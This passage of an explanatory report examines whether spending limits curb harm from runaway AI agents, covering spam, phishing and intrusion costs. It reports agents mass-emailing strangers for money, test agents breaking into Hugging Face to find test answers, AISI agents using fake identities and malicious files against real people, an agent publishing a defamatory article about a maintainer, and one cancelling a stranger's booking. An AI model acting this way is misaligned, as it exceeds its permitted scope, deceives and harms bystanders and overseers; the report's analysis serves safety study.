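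Spammers responded by sending more messages and disguising them more. Filters learned from the messages that readers marked as spam and looked for the same words and links in other messages. Spammers then misspelled the words, varied the links and used accounts they controlled to vote that their own messages were not spam. Over four months in 2009, Yahoo users who had never reported spam cast 63% of the "not spam" votes there.

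Providers also tried to make new accounts harder to open by requiring people to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that uses distorted letters and is meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Spammers hired people to solve them. According to Conversable Economist, the advertised wage fell from nearly $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1 per thousand in 2009, so by then a CAPTCHA added a tenth of a cent to the price of an account.

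Other measures that worked did not rely on the sender's costs either. When Microsoft and its partners seized Rustock's command servers in March 2011, spam worldwide fell by a third. Pressure on the sellers' banks reduced income rather than spending.

Rao and Reiley estimated, in a passage that Digitopoly quotes, that without any defences email users would have received 100 times as much spam and the loss would have exceeded $1 trillion a year. They did not mean the figure literally, since people would have given up on email long before then. But it indicates how much of the potential harm filters prevented. Mail providers and their customers, not the spammers, paid for those filters.

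Sending email is still cheap enough to attract spammers. Spam made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025, according to Kaspersky (2026), a security company. Filters stop most of it. Google's Kumaran (2022) said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. Ramírez (2026), in *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*, reports that Gmail now blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day.

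Filters might not do as well against a runaway agent. They work best on mail that many people receive in similar form, or that comes from a machine with a record of sending spam. The bicycle shop's agent writes each email separately and sends it from a real business's account. Researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda found that AI had written at least 51% of the spam they examined from April 2025. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that spammers mainly used AI to remove errors, and that this makes spam harder to detect. Barracuda had caught all of those messages, so the study shows that filters can stop a good deal of AI-written spam, but it does not show how much gets past them.

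Most other free channels have no such filter. A court that receives a thousand similar claims can't filter them out as spam, and a volunteer who runs a small forum may have to read each post before deciding whether to delete it.

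## Unsolicited email from agents that were short of money

The calculations so far treat a budget only as a limit on how many actions an agent can take, but a budget may also affect which actions it takes. An agent with little money might do less of everything, including harm, and soon stop. Alternatively, an agent that cannot afford to advertise might turn to free methods such as email, much as a new business might start telephoning strangers. In that case, a tighter budget could produce more unwanted messages.

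The main evidence comes from iLands, a platform whose agents emailed journalists, academics and software developers in August and September 2026 to offer to do work for small fees. In many of the emails, the agent said it needed money to keep running.

### A budget that the agent can refill

iLands is a free app on which people create AI agents with names, profiles and lasting memories. The agents talk to one another and sell work on an internal market. Depending on their permissions, they can also search the web and write to outsiders from their own email addresses, according to Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*.

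Each agent has a balance of credits, which iLands calls tokens. They are different from the text tokens for which model providers charge. Kaixin Tang, the founder, explained the system in a post that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) shared. A thousand credits represent about a dollar of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits and spends them on thinking, replying and making things. At zero, it enters "Deep Rest" and is suspended until it receives more credits.

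The balance is a compute budget, but it differs from the budgets that AWS and Microsoft recommend because the agent can refill it by selling something. On iLands, a successful sales email therefore pays for more running time.

The agents spend small sums. Tang said that more than 27,000 agents were each spending an average of 230 credits, or 23 cents, a day. At that rate, the starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. A podcast host commissioned an article from an iLands agent named Sarah Kelly and published it in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026). The agent wrote that a short reply costs about 10 credits, an image 50 to 150, and ten seconds of video as much as 1,000.

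If an email costs one cent, the same as a short reply, even the smallest starting balance covers 300 of them. A $20 sale would add 20,000 credits if the agent kept the whole payment, enough for 87 days at the average rate. Researching each recipient adds to the cost, but even at five cents per email, one sale would cover 400 emails.

### What the recipients counted

One early recipient was the founder of DB Pro, a database program, who had mentioned the program in a long discussion on the forum Hacker News. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* (JayJay), the founder describes how an iLands agent found the comment, read the product's website and offered a report on competitors for $20.

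Smith received an email from "Leo Ashford", an agent that disputed a claim on the error page of his website and then offered its services as a researcher. His article about the episode, *The Worst Spam Emails* (Tedium, 2026), reports over a dozen such messages in three days, at around $25 a job, but also mentions half a dozen in two days. In *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026), another iLands agent argues that these inconsistent counts leave the scale unclear. The counts may come from different days. Smith wrote on 10 September that at least six agents had contacted him in two days, and his article with the higher figure appeared the next day.

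Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and welfare at New York University, received the most messages of any recipient who gave a count. He told the news site 404 Media that he noticed the first on 9 September and received about 40 within a week, some less than half an hour apart. Nearly all began with his research. Most asked for a donation or offered paid work, but some only asked questions (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). While writing that article, 404 Media received three more emails from iLands agents in a few hours.

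The news site Futurism counted more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. One came from "Yun", an agent whose profile picture resembled a child. The email said that Yun had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. It also described a token budget that "drains with every action" (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*).

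These counts come from journalists and a researcher whose published work made them obvious targets, so they do not show how much email the average person received. Kgomo, who also received an offer, points out that estimating the scale of the email would require delivery records for a defined period.

If Sebo spent 30 seconds reading each of the 40 emails, they took 20 minutes of his time, worth about $6.67 at the $20 an hour assumed earlier. At a cent each, the emails cost 40 cents to write, so they did about $17 of harm per dollar spent.

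### The founder's account and the changes

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a company review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The AI researcher Cameron Berg had complained that an email he received was manipulative. It suggested that paying an agent for honest work was an open question in Berg's field. Tang replied that neither iLands nor any person had chosen the recipient or the framing, Tangermann reports.

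The company has an interest in this account being believed, and nobody outside it has published the agents' instructions. Even if the account is accurate, it shows only that the agents were not told to send those emails. iLands still designed a balance that falls with use, let agents refill it with outside earnings and gave them email addresses. Tang posted that agents "earn their own living".

At least one agent may have had more specific instructions. An agent named Valdris was selling a Dungeons & Dragons adventure for 2,500 credits, or $2.50, and asked the games publication Rascal on 11 September to advertise it. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) says the user who created Valdris probably told it to make and market a product. If so, a person chose the goal, but the agent chose whom to email.

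By mid-September, iLands had added an unsubscribe link to its emails. Recipients could use it to block a single thread or all emails from the platform, but only after the first message had arrived. Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, controls to stop further contact and "cross-agent deduplication", which would keep many agents from writing to the same person. If 40 agents each send Sebo one email, each may be within any reasonable limit for a single agent. Preventing this requires a shared record of recipients, like Microsoft's shared ledger of spending.

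The emails continued after the link appeared. On 16 September, the newsletter writer Dan Hon received one from an agent that was 18 days old and had made no sales. It wrote that agents on iLands "have to earn their own keep". Hon published the email in *Dan, stop encouraging it* (Things That Caught My Attention, 2026).

By 23 October, iLands counted 77,508 active agents, nearly three times the number in Tang's September post. On its home page, the company presented two agents that had written to philosophers as success stories. One of them, Zack Addy, wrote to Toby Ord at Oxford and became the earliest agent with verified dollar earnings in the company's records. The company also praised a songwriting agent for choosing a public shopfront over cold outreach. The page's main statistics cover agents, activity on the social network X and published content, but not emails, so they do not show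 whether unsolicited email rose or fell as the number of agents grew.

### Kudzu, and an agent with a few sessions to spend

Not all such emails came from iLands. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes one that 404 Media received in late August from Kudzu, an agent that said it ran on a laptop. Its creator had told it to earn money and had spent $147.17 on computing. Kudzu said it had tried six markets, earned nothing and run out of money. Its email disputed a 404 Media article and offered the journalists its failure as a story. The figures come from that email and a blog post linked in it.

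Kudzu fits the idea that an agent turns to free channels when its money is gone. But it also had a goal of earning money, as did an agent that emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier when it had $4.75 in its wallet and 24 hours to reach $10. Schneier published the email in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*.

An agent built by Stanford student Alexander Yue helps separate the two influences because it had limited money but no instruction to earn more. Yue wrote it in 306 lines of code, gave it web access, persistent memory and a finite credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what to do and who to become. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, the agent noted its limited resources, read philosophy papers and emailed three researchers in February 2026. One was Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge philosopher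 who had recently published a paper on whether AI models could detect their own lack of consciousness.

The email did not ask for money. Shevlin replied, but the agent could not read his answer, perhaps because of an error. Yue thinks the small number of sessions led the agent to make each one meaningful. If he is right, the tight budget is why the agent sent three carefully researched emails instead of hundreds of pitches. However, this was only one run, and Yue did not report what the same agent would have done with unlimited credit.

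Shevlin received a different kind of email in September from Pip, a 12-day-old iLands agent looking for paid work to maintain its balance. His post about the email drew more than a million views, which gave other agents' operators reason to expect that a plea for money would attract attention. The post also prompted Bronsdon to contact iLands agents, which led to the $8 he paid Sarah Kelly. At the average rate of spending, $8 would keep an agent running for about 35 days.

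### Kindness by email

In the AI Village case, the agents were not reported to be short of money, and their goal was not to earn it. AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers, a group chat and a shared goal, then leaves them to work for hours a day. The first goal, in April 2025, was to raise money for charity. In December, the goal was to do random acts of kindness.

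The agents had access to a Google email account and began sending thank-you notes to programmers and teachers. On Christmas Day, one reached the programmer Rob Pike, who objected angrily in public. The developer Simon Willison later worked out that the agents had found Pike's address through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by opening a code change in its plain-text version, which shows the author's email address.

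The agents had also developed a routine for confirming that an email had been sent, which did not include checking whether the recipient wanted it. They had to see the confirmation on screen, check that the number of sent messages had risen by one, and open the sent email to verify its time and recipient.

emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* notes that nobody had told the agents to use email for this goal. After the complaints, the AI Village team changed their prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited messages. A smaller budget would have been a poor substitute for that instruction, because a single email was enough to cause the complaint.

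### What the cases have in common

In a fifth case, DB Pro's founder received a sales email from the marketing agent of a company called Organ on the same day as the iLands offer. The agent questioned the discount on the DB Pro website and did not mention being short of money. With this case included, the five can be grouped by whether the agent had limited money and whether it had something to sell.

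| | Earning or selling was part of the goal | No such goal reported |
|---|---|---|
| Limited money | iLands agents, Kudzu | Yue's agent |
| No shortage reported | Organ's marketing agent | AI Village agents |

Agents sent unsolicited email in all four combinations, so an agent may do this even if it is not short of money and has no goal of earning any. In all five cases, the agent had access to email and a broad task that email could serve.

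Scarcity could still make such email more common, and the iLands case gives some reason to think so. The platform connects earnings to running time, many of the emails mention that connection, and several people received an unusual number of them. The senders' ages are also consistent with this, since Pip was 12 days old and Hon's correspondent was 18 days old, around the time when a small starting balance would run low.

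Each of these points has another explanation. A fast-growing platform has many young agents, whatever their balances. Only 173 of the 27,000 agents in Tang's post, fewer than 1%, were in Deep Rest, so running out of money was rare, though low balances may have been common. An agent may mention being short of money because its model has learned from human writing that hardship makes an appeal more persuasive, so the text of an email is weak evidence of what caused the agent to send it.

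The larger problem is that recipients hear only from agents that write to them. A journalist gets no email from an agent that runs low on money and does nothing, or that finds work on the internal market.

Some agents also chose not to send emails that would have cost them nothing. Valdris read the rules of another games site, EN World, which does not accept AI-generated work, and did not write to it. Yun wrote in its email that it had skipped a publication for the same reason. These agents said they needed money, but a published policy was apparently enough to stop them in these cases. Valdris still emailed Rascal, which also opposes AI-generated work.

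### An experiment that could decide it

Existing experiments with agent budgets have not tested whether a shortage of money leads agents to send unsolicited messages. *BAGEN* tested how well agents predict what they still need to spend, and Microsoft's trials tested whether a budget controls the cost of a run. A test for this effect would give identical agents different budgets and count the unsolicited messages they send.

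It would have to count two things. Let N be the number of actions an agent takes and s the share of them that are unsolicited messages. The number of messages M is then

M = N × s.

A smaller budget reduces the number of actions an agent takes. If scarcity also pushes the agent toward free channels, a larger share of those actions will be unsolicited emails. The total number of emails rises only if that share grows by a larger factor than the number of actions falls. Suppose an agent with an ample budget takes 1,000 actions, of which 2% are unsolicited emails. It sends 20. Cutting the budget by 80% leaves 200 actions. If the share rises to 6%, the agent sends 12 emails, so recipients get fewer despite the shift toward free channels. If the share rises to 15%, it sends 30, which is more than it sent with the larger budget.

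The experimenters could run several hundred agents with the same model, instructions and tools, and randomly assign each a budget of $2, $20 or $200. The tools would include email and some paid alternatives, such as advertising, so that an agent with money had something to spend it on. All mail would go to simulated recipients, and nobody would give the agents further instructions during the run.

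Three variations would help to identify the cause. Half the agents would have a goal of earning money, and the rest a neutral one. Half would be able to refill their budgets from sales. Half would see their remaining balance, while the others would stop without warning when it ran out. Agents that cannot see their balance cannot react to being short of money, so comparing them with agents that can would show the effect of knowing the balance. If the extra emails appeared only among agents that could refill their budgets, operators could prevent them by keeping sales income separate from running costs.

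The simulated recipients are a weakness, since a model might write more freely to inboxes that look artificial. iLands could avoid this problem by examining its own records. Its new agents start with between 3,000 and 10,000 credits. If the amount does not depend on the kind of agent or its user, the company could compare how many strangers were emailed in the first two weeks by the agents that started with the fewest credits and by those that started with the most. It could also check whether agents sent fewer emails after someone gave them credits. A clear drop would be much stronger evidence for the scarcity idea than anything an agent writes about its own finances.

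## What phishing and computer intrusion cost an agent

The emails from iLands took each reader a minute or less to deal with. A phishing email, which tries to trick its reader into giving up money, a password or access to a computer, costs about as much to send as one of these and can do far more damage. Breaking into someone else's computer systems can do even more, but an agent usually has to run its model for longer to do it, and whether a compute budget can get in the way depends on how much longer.

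### The price of a phishing email

The lowest published cost is 0.3 cents per message, from *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. This is the figure assumed earlier for the agent with the $5 budget. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at one person, using facts about that person's life or work. The researchers collected posts from 200 public Instagram profiles and gave them to five models, all old by late-2026 standards: GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.3. The models wrote 17,916 emails, and the researchers found that 10 to 15 posts per person gave a model enough information to write from.

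The team calculated its range of 0.2 to 0.4 cents by having each model write 105 emails and counting the tokens. The range looks too low for GPT-4, which used an average of 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens per email. At the paper's example prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, each email would cost about 1.2 cents. Even at that price, a $5 budget would pay for more than 400 emails.

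The paper also gives each model a success rate, from 60% for Gemma to 94% for GPT-4. The researchers never sent the emails, so these rates don't measure clicks. Instead, they asked 70 people to rate screenshots of emails for suspiciousness from one to five. The AI-written phishing emails scored 2.75, slightly less suspicious than the ordinary office emails shown to the same people, which scored 3.11. Real phishing emails scored 4.44. But the raters were not the people whose posts the models had used, and a plausible email may still fail to get a click.

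### When phishing pays

In an older experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did send the emails. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the study was about phishing. For half of them, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personalized email.

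In an experiment with about 25 people in each group, 12% of those sent an ordinary phishing email clicked on the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that the AI wrote and sent alone, and 56% when a person checked the AI's work first. The groups were too small to detect a modest difference between the AI and the experts, but both got far more clicks than the ordinary email.

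Each AI-generated phishing email cost about four cents in model charges. The web domain added about a cent per email, since a new domain costs around $1 and spam filters tend to start blocking it after 100 emails. Researching and writing an email by hand took the team 34 minutes.

The team then estimated what a criminal could earn. If p is the chance of a click, q the chance that a click leads to a theft, and m the amount stolen, the expected return R on one email is

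R = p × q × m.

The researchers used the click rate from their own study and an industry estimate of $136 lost per victim. They had no good figure for the share of people who click and then lose money, so they substituted the rates at which visitors to legitimate shopping and business sites become customers, of 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%. At the middle rate, an email that costs five cents to send has an expected return of $1.72, so victims would lose about $34 for every dollar the phisher spends on sending. They would lose about $9 per dollar at the low rate and $116 at the high rate.

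Building the tool costs much more than running it. Heiding and colleagues valued their development work at $16,120. Including that cost, they concluded that AI phishing earns more than expert human phishing once the target group reaches about 5,000 people, whichever value of q is right, though the figures in their table put this point nearer 6,200. AI phishing can earn more than expert phishing and still lose money. To break even, a phisher on Russian wages would need to target 2,859 people at the high rate, 10,213 at the middle rate or 54,123 at the low one. Programming time accounts for most of the number of targets needed, so an agent that could write the tool itself would need fewer. If development cost 90% less, the middle figure would fall to about 1,020 people.

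A runaway agent only has to stay within its budget, even if it makes no profit. If someone hijacked the bicycle shop's agent for phishing, its $10 compute budget would cover 250 emails, and the three domains would take about $3 of its $50 payment cap. At the middle rate, three people would lose about $430 between them. Cutting the compute budget to $1 would reduce the expected loss to $43, but the agent could then write only 25 carefully researched invitations a day. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

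A filter may still be able to distinguish phishing emails from legitimate ones. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones. If it did as well in ordinary use, the expected loss per dollar the phisher spends would fall from $34 to about 95 cents. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show how much real mail such a filter would block.

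### What an intrusion costs in model charges

Intruders look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what a system should forbid. An exploit is a working method of using such a flaw. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report what they find, and the testers' fees are a benchmark for an agent's costs.

The cheapest exploits target small pieces of software. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent on packages that programmers add to JavaScript applications. The agent spent an average of 8.4 cents in model charges on each package it exploited.

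Breaking into a whole network costs more. Several research teams have tested agents on GOAD, a practice network with deliberate weaknesses. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an agent took over four of GOAD's five machines for about $28.50. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports costs of $2.68 to $3.63 for each confirmed weakness and $72 to $112 for a full test. It estimates that a junior tester at $150 an hour would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for the same work. The paper warns that a deliberately weak network makes the agent look more capable than it is, and that a human tester also offers judgement and advice on repairs.

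*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison with professionals. It tested ten of them, each paid $2,000, and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of the researchers' own agent found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall. It cost $59 an hour ($944 for 16 hours), close to the $60 an hour that the paper gives for a professional. Another version cost $18 an hour and came seventh. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved some actions that they would normally have blocked, so a real intruder would probably have achieved less for the money.

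The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried something similar on a copy of its own research platform. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. The model started with an ordinary researcher's access, so this figure excludes the cost of gaining initial access. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some of the activity.

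### Where a compute budget binds

Well-made software is harder to attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, assembled 898 test cases from real flaws in widely used programs, including the Linux kernel and the part of Google's browser that runs JavaScript. The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn them into a working exploit. GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times, at an average cost of $34.55 per attempt. An attacker pays for the failures too, so the cost of one success is

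$34.55 × 898 / 120 ≈ $259.

The same calculation gives $423 for GPT-5.4 and $1,303 for Claude Opus 4.6. Real attacks would cost more, because these agents did not have to find the flaw and the researchers had switched off standard protections.

Leaving out failures can make an attack look much cheaper than it is. Liverton Security's *What Claude Mythos Actually Costs to Run* repeats Anthropic's figure of about $50 for finding one vulnerability, but the search that found it cost $20,000. The same paper reports that Anthropic's Mythos model produced exploits, for under $2,000 each, that gave full control of a Linux system.

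The table shows how many successes a budget would buy at these average prices. The university figure is the $944 bill divided by the nine vulnerabilities.

| Target | Cost of one success | $10 buys | $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small JavaScript package | 8.4 cents | 119 | About 11,900 |
| Weakness in the practice network | $3.63 | 2 | 275 |
| Vulnerability in the university network | $105 | 0 | 9 |
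| ExploitGym case, using GPT-5.5 | $259 | 0 | 3 |
| Full control of a Linux system | Under $2,000 | 0 | Perhaps none |

The bicycle shop's $10 budget would therefore be an obstacle to a difficult intrusion. An agent with $1,000 for a long programming job could spend far more on one, and its operator cannot cut the budget to $10 without losing the job. The damage from a successful intrusion can easily exceed the cost of the attack. If three specialists at $150 an hour each spend a 40-hour week cleaning up after a $2,000 attack, their time alone costs $18,000, or $9 for each dollar spent on the attack. At the extreme, Heiding and colleagues cite a breach at the casino company MGM that cost $100 million.

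Smaller budgets make agents less successful. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. In other AISI tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But performance falls by a much smaller proportion than the budget. If a tenfold increase adds 59%, cutting the budget by 90% removes about 37% of the agent's progress.

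The cost of an intrusion also depends on the price per token. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports that the best such run completed 22 steps. Mythos, which costs five times as much per token, completed all 32. If it used as many tokens, that run cost around $400.

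Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheaper. The same simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far. Shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek. A $10 budget would cover 35 of these tasks with DeepSeek but not one with Opus 4.5. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

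The software around the model can affect the price as much as the model does. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), one agent design solved all ten vulnerability tasks for $8.58, while another using the same model solved five for $49.34. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), several GLM-5.2 agents shared the work on ExploitGym cases. They solved 79 of 225 cases and spent $4.80 per case, compared with about $147 for GPT-5.6. Their cost per success was between $14 and $53, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The 225 cases may have been easier than the full set, so the comparison with GPT-5.5's $259 is rough.

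Some agents cost almost nothing to run. *PentestChain* (2026) describes a penetration-testing agent that uses fixed rules for most of its attack logic. The agent first tries a model on the user's own computer, then the free tiers of cloud providers.

A deliberate attacker can also raise the budget, so spending caps matter more when the operator did not intend an attack. Two such cases occurred in the summer of 2026.

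### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off and no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) says the models used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to get online. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went looking for them.

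Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with its public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

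The agents also used four accounts on four other online services after finding the login details exposed on the internet. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. OpenAI also had to rebuild parts of its research systems. In a related episode on 4 July, heavy use by agents had knocked out one of its internal services.

OpenAI's description of the intrusion mentions no purchases. The agents relied on exposed credentials, other people's accounts and free web services, so a spending limit of zero would probably have made no difference.

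A compute budget might have ended some runs sooner. OpenAI's statement does not give the cost of the intrusion, but at $147 per case, running GPT-5.6 on all 898 cases in the test would cost about $132,000. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a budget small enough to rule out a break-in might have defeated that purpose.

The agents also shared what they found. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials and posted them on an improvised message board that agents in later runs could read. The search used only the first run's budget, and later agents could get the credentials just by reading a note. A separate budget for each run would not have prevented this.

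OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about the test on 27 June, but staff decided that the run did not need to stop. The alert that led the company to discover the intrusion came on 19 July, after unusual activity by accounts on its internal systems, and like the first alert, it was not about spending.

### Malicious files sent to real people

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system on which agents were attacking simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off filters that the models' developers use to prevent misuse.

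In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained malicious code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being instructed to.

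The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but the people involved lost time, and GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help clean up. AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

AISI's public account does not mention a purchase either. The agent used GitHub accounts and an online file-transfer service, both commonly free to use. It was trying to solve its task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed the permitted scope to succeed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI's monitoring caught the traffic after three days of this activity, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

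### Attackers who do not need to cash out

A thief still has to turn a stolen password into money, and banks can make this difficult, as they did for the sellers behind spam. In Heiding and colleagues' formula, pressure from banks lowers q, the chance that a click leads to a theft. Halving the middle estimate of q raises the number of people a phisher must target to break even from 10,213 to about 22,400. This is a serious obstacle to fraud, and cheaper emails would not remove it.

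A cost that makes an attack unprofitable does not stop people who want something other than money. Heiding and colleagues left such attacks out of their calculation, such as the 2016 phishing email to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A spy can use a campaign's emails without selling them, and a saboteur who deletes a company's files isn't trying to sell anything. Lin and colleagues note that states have begun to use AI in their cyber operations. An intelligence agency could easily afford $1,303 per exploit, though that cost might deter a petty criminal.

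The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems did so to get answers to a test. They could use the answers as soon as they read them, so there was no payment for a bank to block.

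## Harassment and interference that take a single action

Spam and phishing do more harm the more messages an agent sends, so a small enough budget would at least reduce the damage. Other kinds of harm take only one action, such as publishing an article about a named person, wiping a mailbox or cancelling a stranger's booking.

### The rejected code

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh after he turned down its code. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month.

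Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib was struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code and had begun to require a human behind each contribution. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. It submitted a change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh had identified the improvement himself and left it open as practice for new programmers, although describing it took him longer than making the change would have. He routinely closed the agent's request. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

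On 11 February, the agent replied on GitHub with a link to an article on its own website and told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. The 1,100-word article used this material to portray him as an insecure hypocrite protecting his territory, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised, but left the article online and kept submitting code to other projects.

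About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its article. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and had to withdraw its report. Shambaugh worries that an employer's AI software might one day find the agent's article and repeat its claims.

### What the operator said

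Six days after the article appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its instructions were to find and fix bugs, blog often about the work, and schedule these tasks itself. The operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

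The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before the agent published it. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

A text file defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

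Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent's GitHub record favours the first explanation. It worked day and night for 59 hours, and it researched and published two long posts faster than a person could have. But the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, and Shambaugh had no logs of their messages to the agent. A spending limit would have worked the same way whether or not the operator directed the article, because the article would have cost the same to produce.

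### The price of the article

Nobody has published the agent's bill, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so the cost has to be an estimate. Suppose the agent paid the same prices as the bicycle shop's, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose also that it made 25 model calls to research, write and publish the article, with 20,000 input tokens in each. It wrote 10,000 tokens in total, of which the article itself took about 1,500. The cost is then

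25 × 20,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 10,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $1.10.

At five times those prices, the article would have cost $5.50. GitHub hosted the website through a free service, so a payment cap would have recorded nothing.

The cost can also be estimated without using prices. Shambaugh found that the agent published the article eight hours into the 59-hour run and was active at regular intervals throughout. If it spent money at a steady rate, everything it had done by then, including the rejected code, took about 14% of the cost of the run. Any budget large enough for three days of fixing bugs would therefore also be large enough for the article.

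Shambaugh spent hours that day writing his first reply. If it took four hours, then at the $20 an hour assumed earlier he lost $80 worth of time, or about $73 for each dollar the agent spent. This estimate excludes any damage to his reputation, which is the larger concern and much harder to price.

The operator may also have considered the cost. In a later comment on GitHub, the agent wrote that after the attack it had received guidance not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. Shambaugh found the comment confused and gave it little weight.

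### A stranger on a waiting list

In August 2026, an Australian man's OpenClaw assistant interfered with another customer's booking at his gym. He had asked it to book his morning workouts. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got around the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months in advance. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list.

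Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an AI agent found that a flaw in a live booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and used the flaw to remove a stranger from the waitlist. The agent said it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1".

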